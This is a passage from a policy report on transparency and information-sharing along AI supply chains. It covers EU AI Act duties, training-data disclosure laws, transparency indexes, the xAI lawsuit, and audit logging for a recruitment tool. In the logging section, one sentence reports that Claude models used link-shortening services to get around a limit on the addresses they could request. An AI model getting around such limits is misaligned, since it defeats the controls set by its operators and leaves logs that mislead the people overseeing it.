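- changes that the provider planned at the time of its first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements
- the measures for human oversight
- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates
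- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

This list is much better for oversight than Annex XII. An employer that receives accuracy figures and known risks can decide which scores its reviewers should distrust. But the vendor has to produce most of these figures itself, because the developer's minimum documentation contains none. The vendor also has to report the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and it could argue that people with career gaps are not such a group.

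The employer may not even learn whose model it is using. Article 13 requires the identity of the provider, which is the vendor, and doesn't mention the developer. In their checklist, Punzi and colleagues ask vendors to justify leaving the developer out. If the vendor does leave it out, the employer won't know whose public documents to look up.

### Direct contact or a chain of contracts

A vendor can sign an agreement only with suppliers it knows about. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers how Article 25(4) could work when there are many suppliers. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, published the paper in a series that Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other members supported or contributed to. The paper states that the members bear no responsibility for its contents. Two of the three named companies sell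 AI services to other businesses or supply the platforms on which others build, so they could benefit from the limits the paper recommends on suppliers' duties.

Schnurr compares two ways for information to reach the provider of a high-risk system. With direct flows, every supplier deals with that provider. If the vendor used Microsoft's Copilot, which is built on an OpenAI model, Microsoft and OpenAI would each inform the vendor separately. With chain-based flows, OpenAI would inform Microsoft and Microsoft would inform the vendor. The wording of Article 25(4) suggests the direct route, since it mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system. Schnurr nevertheless prefers the chain, because each firm already knows its own suppliers and has contracts with them. A vendor may not know about suppliers further up the chain, such as annotation firms, and so couldn't negotiate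 with them directly.

Schnurr acknowledges a serious weakness in the chain. Article 25(4) largely leaves open what Microsoft's own supplier would have to tell Microsoft. That depends on the contract between them, and if the contract doesn't match what the vendor needs, the vendor won't get the information. Schnurr asks for official guidance on how far up the chain the duties should extend.

A supplier should send information unprompted when the customer couldn't know that it exists. If the developer replaces its model in March, for example, the vendor may not notice anything to ask about. The vendor should ask when the need comes from its own product, for instance when it wants to know why the tool scores applicants with career gaps lower. To send updates, the supplier must keep channels open to all its customers with high-risk products, and answering requests can mean repeating the same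 work many times. Schnurr recommends that contracts provide for both updates and requests. Vendors should also send information upstream, so that a developer who hears about a failure from one vendor can warn the rest.

Some services that an AI tool uses have no contract with the tool's vendor. For example, an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out steps by itself, may call a search engine while it works. If the recruitment tool looked up an applicant's former employer this way, the result could affect the score, but the search company would not know it was contributing to a hiring decision. A written agreement with each such service seems infeasible. The open-source exemption doesn't help either, because a service that is free to use generally has no open-source licence. In practice, the vendor would have to restrict which services the tool may call and save what they return. This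 raises the problem of access to suppliers' logs, which a later section covers.

### How much suppliers should owe

Schnurr would limit the duties in Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, which Article 25(4) doesn't currently provide for, but this wouldn't protect a supplier that marketed its product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. A request for information would have to be necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and the provider could ask for more about components that strongly influence the system's risks.

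One argument for such limits is that a supplier with thousands of customers could receive so many speculative questions that urgent ones would have to wait. Some suppliers might withdraw from high-risk markets, depriving fields such as medicine of useful tools. Rules written for high-risk systems could also end up applying to ordinary web services that have little to do with AI. Trade secrets are another concern. Article 25(5) protects them in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, so Schnurr relies on a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, for the same protection. He suggests that suppliers could show the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer, but notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this.

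One objection to these limits is that the firm that knows most about a risk may have no contract with the firm that must manage it. Suppose the vendor buys the language model through a cloud host. Under Schnurr's proposal, only the host would owe the vendor anything under Article 25(4), and the host may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model. The developer would still owe the Annex XII documentation, but that is the thin list described above. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, research that Microsoft funded, instead suggests keeping the user primarily responsible while also taking account of each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

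Requiring requests to be necessary seems reasonable and gives suppliers most of the protection they need against speculative questions. The direct-contract limit is harder to defend unless the law also obliges each supplier to obtain the relevant information from its own suppliers. Otherwise, a firm could avoid its duty to inform by selling through an intermediary. Letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses creates a similar problem, because proving that a supplier "knew and accepted" a use would require internal records that the vendor doesn't have.

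### What gets lost on the way

Information can disappear even when every firm cooperates fairly well. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that it must pass from the annotation firm to the developer, the cloud host, the vendor, the employer and finally the applicant. If each of these five handovers independently preserves 80% of what the applicant needs, only about 33% arrives (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This result depends on the losses being independent. If every firm held back the same fifth, such as everything about annotation, 80% would arrive. If each held back a different fifth of the original, none of it would arrive.

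What does arrive may also be wrong. An earlier section described the finding by Hopkins and colleagues that explanations of a hiring tool's scores become less accurate along a chain. Their result is a ceiling on the expected squared error in the last firm's explanation. For a chain of *d* firms,

*E*(last) ≤ *C*^(*d*−1) × *E*(first) + *K* × (1 + *C* + *C*² + … + *C*^(*d*−2))

where *E*(first) is the error of the firm furthest upstream, and *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and the noise in the estimates. The first term is the error that the last firm inherits, which each handover can multiply by *C*. The rest is new error that the later firms add when they estimate how their own models behave. To take invented values again, if *C* = 2, *K* = 1 and *E*(first) = 1, the ceiling is 3 for two firms and 31 for five. If *C* were 0.5, it would stay below 2 however long the chain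 became. The proof assumes smooth models and random errors that average to zero and are independent of what happened upstream, which may not hold if several suppliers build on the same model.

In the simulations mentioned earlier, Hopkins and colleagues arranged the firms in trees, so that each bought from one or more suppliers, which bought from suppliers of their own. In each of 50 trials, they used LIME to explain the final output for 100 inputs. LIME changes an input slightly many times and fits a straight-line approximation to the results. They explained each output twice, once with access to the whole chain and once by combining the explanations each firm would have passed on, and compared the two.

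As chains became longer or wider, the squared difference between the two explanations grew for the typical input and for the worst-affected tenth. For the least-affected tenth it seemed to shrink slightly, though the numbers were tiny. At all three levels, reversing a decision took more effort with the passed-along explanation. A rejected applicant who followed it might spend a year on a qualification when a smaller change would have been enough.

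Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a law requiring explanations must either keep supply chains short or demand greater accuracy from suppliers as chains grow. The last firm in the chain could also query its suppliers' models directly, but one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which would greatly raise its costs. A vendor therefore has good reason to negotiate for cheap access to its suppliers' models as well as for documents, so that it can test the assembled tool instead of relying on its suppliers' separate accounts of the parts.

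A second study in the same paper concerns choices that customers inherit without being told. Suppose a developer trains a model to satisfy one definition of fairness, and a vendor then fine-tunes it (trains it further on the vendor's own data). Hopkins and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that the vendor can undo the developer's choice, but only by doing worse on its other aims, such as accuracy or a different kind of fairness. The vendor would want to know about the choice before building on the model, but in the documentation form, the entries on what the developer optimised for and how it dealt with bias in the data are for regulators only.

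### Who can insist on better terms

Whether a vendor gets more information than the law requires depends largely on its bargaining power. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes the large cloud companies as indispensable to almost every firm that deploys AI, because they supply the computing, storage and networks. Cen and colleagues note that firms controlling such resources can set prices and indirectly control the risks further down the chain. If a small recruitment vendor asks for a developer's bias tests, the developer can tell it to accept the standard terms or find another supplier, which may disclose no more.

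The vendor has one source of leverage that doesn't depend on its size. Since 31 July 2026, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has let firms report developers that they believe have breached the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the duty to supply documentation. To use the channel, the vendor must identify itself, give its reasons and provide enough information for the Commission to assess them. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a vendor that depends on one developer may still hesitate, since the developer could guess who complained.

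Schnurr expects market incentives to help, because vendors with high-risk products will prefer suppliers that support their compliance. But he concedes that unequal power can prevent a fair agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it is most needed. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate such an incident, but places no equivalent duty to cooperate on its suppliers. Their help depends on Article 25(4) and the contract. A vendor should therefore settle in advance what the developer will hand over after an incident, how quickly, and what happens if it refuses.

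Shared contract terms can spare weaker parties from negotiating alone. In 2023, a group of public-procurement specialists, with the European Commission's support, drafted model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Punzi and colleagues see these clauses as an emerging reference that could make negotiations less unequal, and mention sample clauses from the Society for Computers and Law as another starting point. A large public buyer can make such terms a condition of bidding, which an individual employer usually can't. But a municipality's contract binds the vendor, not the developer. Unless the vendor has matching terms with its own suppliers, it may promise the municipality records that it has no right to demand from them.

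## What developers have to publish, and what they have published

Small vendors that can't negotiate with a developer can still read what it publishes, as can applicants, journalists, and novelists who suspect that a model was trained on their books. Four laws in the EU, California and New York now set the minimum that developers must publish.

| Rule | Who must publish | What they must publish | Start |
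|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones | A summary of training content, on an official template | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to the Californian public and released since 2022 | Documentation of training data, on 12 topics | 1 January 2026 |
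| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A report on each new model; for the larger firms, also a safety framework | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Nearly the same as SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |

### Training data

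The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the EU template a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's six pages. The developer first identifies itself, the model, and the broad types of data, such as text or images. It then lists its data sources under six headings: public datasets, private datasets, content scraped from websites, user data, synthetic data (generated by an AI system), and anything else. Finally, it explains how it handled limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

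Under the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The summary's fields reflect this compromise. Developers give the size of their data in broad ranges, and for scraped content they list the top 10% of domain names by volume, according to *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from the European think tank Open Future. A newspaper will probably find its website on such a list, but a photographer with a small portfolio site probably won't, even if the developer copied her pictures.

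AB 2013 has no template. The current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35* (2025), requires a "high-level summary" that covers:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers, and their types
- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
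- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified it, and why
- when the developer collected it and first used it
- whether development involved synthetic data.

Half of the twelve topics start with "whether", so a developer can address much of the list in a few words. An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators replaced this with the high-level summary partly because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. It is now unclear whether a developer can list its sources together without saying which dataset any of them supplied.

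AB 2013 also covers firms that substantially modify someone else's system, including by fine-tuning it. The recruitment vendor in the running example might therefore have to publish its own summary, but only if a tool sold to employers counts as publicly available, which is doubtful. The statute has no penalties. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) points to California's general unfair competition law as the likely means of enforcement.

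### Catastrophic risk

SB 53 focuses instead on catastrophic risk. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The enacted text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

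Every developer above the computing threshold must publish seven basic facts when it releases a model: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers above the revenue threshold must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework explaining how they set risk thresholds, choose safeguards, secure unreleased models and respond to incidents. An employer couldn't learn from any of this whether the model marks down applicants with career gaps. The employer might at least learn from the intended uses and restrictions that the developer rules out using it for recruitment, which matters because of the exceptions described in the previous section.

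SB 53 has a rule on redactions that the training data laws could usefully copy. A developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This lets readers see that something is missing and investigators know that the original exists.

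New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that largely follows California's SB 53, including its rule on redactions. The bill published by the Senate still differs from SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while California asks how they "approach" it. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners with a new state office every two years. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states require reports of serious incidents, which the next section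 covers.

### What the EU summaries contain

The EU duty had little visible effect for several months. In December 2025 Open Future looked at the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral and found only short passages about training data. OpenAI's passage on GPT-5 was a single sentence that listed public information from the internet and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers.

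In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues, of Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, searched for summaries by every route they could think of, including model pages, legal pages, technical reports and search engines. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They eventually found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled one.

To grade these, they broke the template into 242 metrics, each of which tests one quality of one piece of information, such as the developer's name or contact details. An evaluator scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for importance. Averaging the weighted scores gives a transparency grade, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade, which combines accessibility and comprehension.

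The grades are useful for comparing documents, but they have limits. The researchers chose the weights. One person scored each summary and a second checked the scores, so nobody knows how closely an independent team's scores would match. The evaluators also had no access to the training data, so a summary can earn an A and still be false. Fields that don't apply are left out of the calculation, which can raise a short document's score. Bria AI, for example, trained its image model only on licensed data. The template includes relatively few questions about such data, and Bria AI's summary scored 95% for usefulness.

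By early December 2026, the team's website, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. The team had graded 64 of them and named another 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none that the team could find. The table compares some small open developers with four of the largest companies.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
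|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |

The last column is preliminary because the Act doesn't specify exactly where developers must publish the summaries. Some of the missing ones may exist, and the lab invites corrections. Still, it's hard to explain Google's row only by the lab failing to find summaries that exist.

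Small developers did better. A developer that built its model from well-known public datasets can name them without much work or legal risk, which seems a more likely explanation than releasing the model openly. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models but got a D+ on both measures for DeepSeek-V4. Nvidia got a B for transparency for its Nemotron 3 family despite being a large company.

The large companies, though, have gone from publishing a sentence or two in December 2025 to publishing full documents with mediocre grades a year later. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in between, and the lab cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the Office is now investigating compliance with the duty. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the prospect of fines helped.

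### A rightsholder reads a weak summary

Microsoft's document on its language model Phi-4 received the lowest grades. Where the template asks whether the developer used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question. The section on scraped content scored zero for both transparency and usefulness, and the section on public datasets scored 4% for transparency and zero for usefulness. A journalist who wants to know whether Microsoft trained Phi-4 on her articles can't learn which websites it copied, if any, or which existing datasets it used, so she can't look for her newspaper in them. The questions about user data were missing from the document.

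The document was titled "Data Summary" and didn't mention the AI Act, so Microsoft may not have meant it as the official summary. Microsoft also has until August 2027 to publish one, because Phi-4 came out in December 2024.

A complete summary would help the journalist more, but perhaps not enough. If her newspaper's domain were on the list, she would know that the developer had copied something from the site, but not which articles. If the domain were absent, the site might still have been copied but fall outside the top 10%. The yes-or-no lookup for individual documents that Shen and colleagues propose would answer her question directly, but neither the EU nor California requires one. The template headings that Blankvoort and colleagues list include none for the instructions given to human annotators, so a summary graded A+ could still omit the career-gap instruction in the running example.

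### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners ask developers for far more than the law does. Each year since 2023, their index has scored large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on the resources that went into the model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. An employer that wanted to see past its accountability horizon would start with two of them. One covers the instructions the developer gave to people who produced its training data, and the other covers where those people work, what they earn and what protections they have.

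The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The industry's transparency probably fell by less than the 17-point drop in the average score suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them the average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% a year earlier to 30%. For six of the thirteen companies scored, the Stanford team had to collect the information itself, with some help from an AI agent. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they can publish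 new information in the process.

But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Stricter questions seem unlikely to fully explain these drops, because IBM's and Writer's scores rose under the same questions. Refusing to take part is also a choice about transparency, even if it makes the scores harder to compare.

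Training data remained one of the weakest areas. Companies tended to score poorly on disclosing what their data contained and how they acquired it. The indicators on acquisition include the ones on data workers. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model's abilities. A model that has seen the test questions will look better than it is, which can mislead a vendor choosing between models. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and components.

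The index and the Dublin grades can also differ. IBM leads the index, yet the AI Accountability Lab found no EU summary for any of four IBM models. The index counts information wherever a company publishes it, whereas the lab looks for one particular document. The index would therefore be more useful to a vendor researching IBM, while the lab's grades would be more useful to a regulator enforcing Article 53.

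### What the public knows about harm

The publications covered so far are mostly about how developers build models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what 13 organisations disclose about the effects of their models, based on a review of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose partners include several of the large developers.

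It found the most progress in information about how AI is used. The public now knows more than ever about what people do with AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, for example, but not how often other kinds of misuse occur. They warn that AI may hurt entry-level workers, but they have published no research on how workers in their own supply chains are recruited or abused.

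Partnership on AI also worries that recent laws and voluntary commitments send more information to governments privately. Under California's SB 53, for example, large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Confidentiality may be sensible for security, but it means outsiders can't use the summaries to judge either the developer or the state.

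### Why silence doesn't force disclosure

There is an economic argument that laws like these shouldn't be necessary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, buyers who treat silence as bad news will force sellers to reveal what they know.

Suppose the quality of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every developer kept quiet, buyers would expect 50, so developers above 50 would gain by proving their quality. The remaining silent developers would average 25, so those above 25 would then disclose too, followed by those above 12.5, and so on. In general, if all developers below a threshold *t* are silent, buyers expect their models to have an average quality of *t*/2. Developers just below *t* then gain by disclosing,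 so the threshold keeps falling until only the very worst developer has nothing to gain.

This has not happened in AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five of the most important developers, all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that the companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little benefit in a very high one. Several of the theorem's assumptions don't hold in AI, and most of these failures give developers a reason to stay silent.

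The unravelling argument assumes that **disclosure is free**. If disclosure costs *c*, a developer at the threshold *t* is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. With a cost of 20, the unravelling stops at 40, and everyone below that stays silent. A large company can prepare a summary cheaply, but publishing it could lead to expensive lawsuits. Anthropic settled one copyright case over training data for $1.5 billion.

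**Buyers know that the developer has the information.** Suppose half of all developers never ran a particular test, and buyers can't tell which half. With the same numbers, developers with results below about 41 can then withhold them and pass as developers that never ran the test. As the first section described, record-keeping in AI supply chains is poor enough that buyers can believe a developer that says it doesn't have the information.

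**Developers can prove that what they disclose is true.** Outsiders can rarely check a list of training data, so developers who publish an honest list get less credit than they should. A later section covers ways to check these lists.

**The theory assumes that the people who want the information are customers**, who can respond to a developer's silence by not buying. A job applicant may assume the worst about the language model behind her rejection, but she was not a potential buyer, and a novelist's suspicion doesn't lose the developer a sale either. The theory fits the evidence better where buyers have influence. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses got about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models. With only thirteen companies, the pattern could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if business customers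 ask questions before they sign.

A legal duty to publish changes how much can be inferred when a developer publishes nothing. In January 2026, almost no developers had published an EU summary, so the lack of one was weak evidence about any particular developer. Now that 80 summaries have been published, a missing one needs an explanation.

### Why developers hold back

The reason developers give most openly for withholding details about their training data is competition. In its lawsuit against California, xAI argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It later added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

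Open Future replies that the large developers all start from roughly the same material, everything publicly available that they could get, so their summaries would be nearly identical and reveal no secrets. This is plausible for the bulk of the text used in early training, and Open Future limits its claim to that. It is less convincing for licensed archives, data from human experts, and filtering methods, where companies may differ. The obvious answer is to publish full information about the public text and an outline of the rest, which is close to what the EU template does. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), argues more bluntly that xAI wants trade secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works that it got from other people.

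Security is a good reason to withhold some information, such as how a company protects its unreleased models or the details of a test for biological weapons. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let developers redact it. But the names of the most-scraped websites seem unlikely to help an attacker.

Fear of copyright suits is probably a stronger motive for withholding sources than developers admit, because a list of sources can help people who might sue. But it fails as an argument against the EU summary, since one of the summary's stated purposes is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. A better argument is that some disclosures aren't feasible. AB 412, a bill that California legislators were again considering in June 2026, would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects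 that this information often doesn't exist and that nobody can realistically obtain it. Works on the internet don't come with reliable ownership records, so the objection has some force against AB 412, but it doesn't apply to AB 2013 or the EU template, which ask for sources rather than individual works.

### xAI against California

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and published a short disclosure the next day. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. It asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

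Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block the California law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but said xAI had described the industry in general and never identified anything distinctive about its own data. xAI had also acknowledged in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap. In response to xAI's argument that the word "dataset" was vague, he noted that xAI used it throughout the complaint without difficulty.

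The free speech claim came closest to succeeding. US courts apply strict scrutiny to many laws that compel speech, and few laws survive it. They are more lenient with laws that compel commercial speech, such as information that helps customers choose a product. Bernal thought that AB 2013 was probably a law of this kind and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He accepted that some consumers could learn something useful from a summary of training data. But there was little evidence on whether California had required more disclosure than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point.

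xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, and the constitutional questions would go back to the lower court.

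The reasoning could nevertheless affect every law in this section except the EU's. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling applying strict scrutiny would also endanger SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies firmer grounds to sue and delay new rules. California's supporters therefore want a more lenient test than the one Bernal used. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products help the public make informed decisions, and that AB 2013 doesn't appear to burden xAI's own speech unduly. Apart from federal attempts to override state AI laws, which a later section covers, this case is the main legal threat to public disclosure in the United States. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer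 who worked on another brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expects the courts to lean towards the state.

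## Logs, version histories and incident reports

A rejected job applicant or a court usually wants to know what a recruitment tool did with one application on a particular day. A developer's public summary can't show this, because it describes the model only in general. The applicant or court needs a log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of what the system did. They also need the version history of the model and the tool, because the same application may get a different score after either is updated. If nobody outside the firm that holds the logs noticed that something went wrong, they depend on that firm to report it.

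### What the AI Act requires firms to log

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events throughout its lifetime that are relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, and who verified the results. Because there is no such list for recruitment tools, a vendor could log scores and error messages, leave out what the reviewer did, and argue that it had complied.

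Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26(6) the deployer, to keep any of these logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties start for recruitment tools in December 2027. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but may be able to delete logs after six months, so an investigator in the second year of a dispute could find a full description of the tool and no record of what it did.

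Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a fuller record. Each entry gives the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and the model, dataset and deployment involved. Human decisions go into the same record as technical events. If a manager approves a new version or waives a normal control, the entry gives the manager's name, the reason and any conditions.

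Applied to the recruitment tool, a useful entry would contain:

- the time
- the exact versions of the model, the vendor's instructions and the employer's settings
- the application as the model received it
- the score and summary as the model returned them
- any tools the model called, and what they returned
- what the reviewer opened, changed and decided.

Logs often lack what the tools returned. Schnurr points out that some inputs to an AI system stay stable while others, such as a database the system searches before answering, change constantly. If the log contains only the search query, nobody can later recover what the model read. Logged web addresses can also mislead. Anthropic found several of its Claude models using link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of addresses they could request, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder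 Tip* (2026). A log of requested addresses alone would then contain short links instead of the pages they lead to.

### One rejection, entry by entry

Suppose the applicant with the three-year career gap complains that nobody read her application. The vendor and the employer combine their logs for that day.

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Vendor | Application 4471 arrives, and the tool stores the full text |
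| 09:14:03 | Vendor | The tool sends the text to the model "hr-model" with version 12 of the instructions |
| 09:14:09 | Vendor | The model returns a score of 58 and a summary that mentions a three-year gap |
| 09:14:09 | Vendor | The tool compares the score with the employer's cut-off of 60 and marks the applicant "not recommended" |
| 16:40:31 | Employer | Reviewer 7 opens the summary |
| 16:40:43 | Employer | Reviewer 7 confirms the rejection without opening the application |

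Her complaint is largely justified. A person did make the decision, but only after spending 12 seconds on a machine-written summary. If the version histories show that the employer raised its cut-off from 55 to 60 the day before, she would have passed under the old setting. If they show that version 12 of the instructions was the first to include a request for employment gaps, that probably explains why the summary mentions hers.

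None of this shows that the gap lowered her score. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. Testing whether the gap lowered her score would require the reruns described earlier, on the same model, but the log identifies the model only as "hr-model", which may not be enough to find it.

### When the supplier has the log, or the model changes under the same name

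The vendor can log what it sent to the model and what came back. The developer or cloud host may also have recorded which model version produced the reply, whether the service cut off part of a long application, and whether a safety filter changed the reply, but the vendor normally doesn't see these logs. Article 19 doesn't require the vendor to keep them, because they aren't under its control, and it doesn't bind the developer, because the developer isn't the tool's provider. Unless the vendor's contracts cover supplier logs, the host can delete them after 30 days, so they may be gone when an applicant complains after 60.

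The number of missing logs grows with the number of suppliers. Schnurr describes systems in which several specialised AI agents, each running on its own model, work on one task. The records behind a score from such a system could be spread across three or four firms, and matching them would require an identifier that all the firms had stored.

Silent changes are harder to notice. Developers often offer a general name for their newest model, as well as dated names for fixed versions. If "hr-model" is a general name and the developer replaces the model overnight, the vendor's log will look the same before and after. The tool will then score people with a model the vendor has never tested.

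The vendor can request a dated version of the model, if there is one, and store any version identifier returned with each answer. It can also send the same test applications to the model every day and compare the scores. Suppose that a score typically varies by 5 points (one standard deviation) when the tool scores the same application repeatedly. With 10 test applications, the difference between two days' averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a real shift of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from random variation. With 100 applications, the standard error is about 0.7 points, and the same shift would be easy to detect. But an average can hide a change that affects only some people, so the vendor should include pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap.

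Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for suppliers that won't share their logs. With each answer, the developer would send the vendor a signed reference to the matching entry in its own log, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. The vendor would store these beside the score. An investigator with the power to demand the entry would know which one to ask for and could check that the developer had produced the right one. This is a sensible compromise because the developer keeps its secrets, but it requires developers to cooperate, and the software Ojewale and colleagues published doesn't demonstrate the exchange between firms.

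### How a chain of hashes exposes tampering

An employer facing a discrimination claim has a motive to edit its log. Ojewale and colleagues make editing detectable with a hash chain. A hash function turns a text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different hash. For each new entry, the software computes and stores a hash of the entry combined with the previous entry's hash. For the first entry, it uses the fixed value "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. To check the log, an auditor's program repeats every calculation and reports the first entry where its result differs from the stored hash.

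Their software uses a standard function called SHA-256, but a toy function shows the principle. It starts with 500. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry, a score of 58, gives 500 × 37 + 58 = 18,558, so the first hash is 558. The second entry, the cut-off of 60, gives 558 × 37 + 60 = 20,706, so the second hash is 706. The table also shows what happens if someone later changes the score to 48 to make the rejection look less close.

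| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Edited value | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score | 58 | 558 | 48 | 548 |
| 2. Cut-off | 60 | 706 | 60 | 336 |
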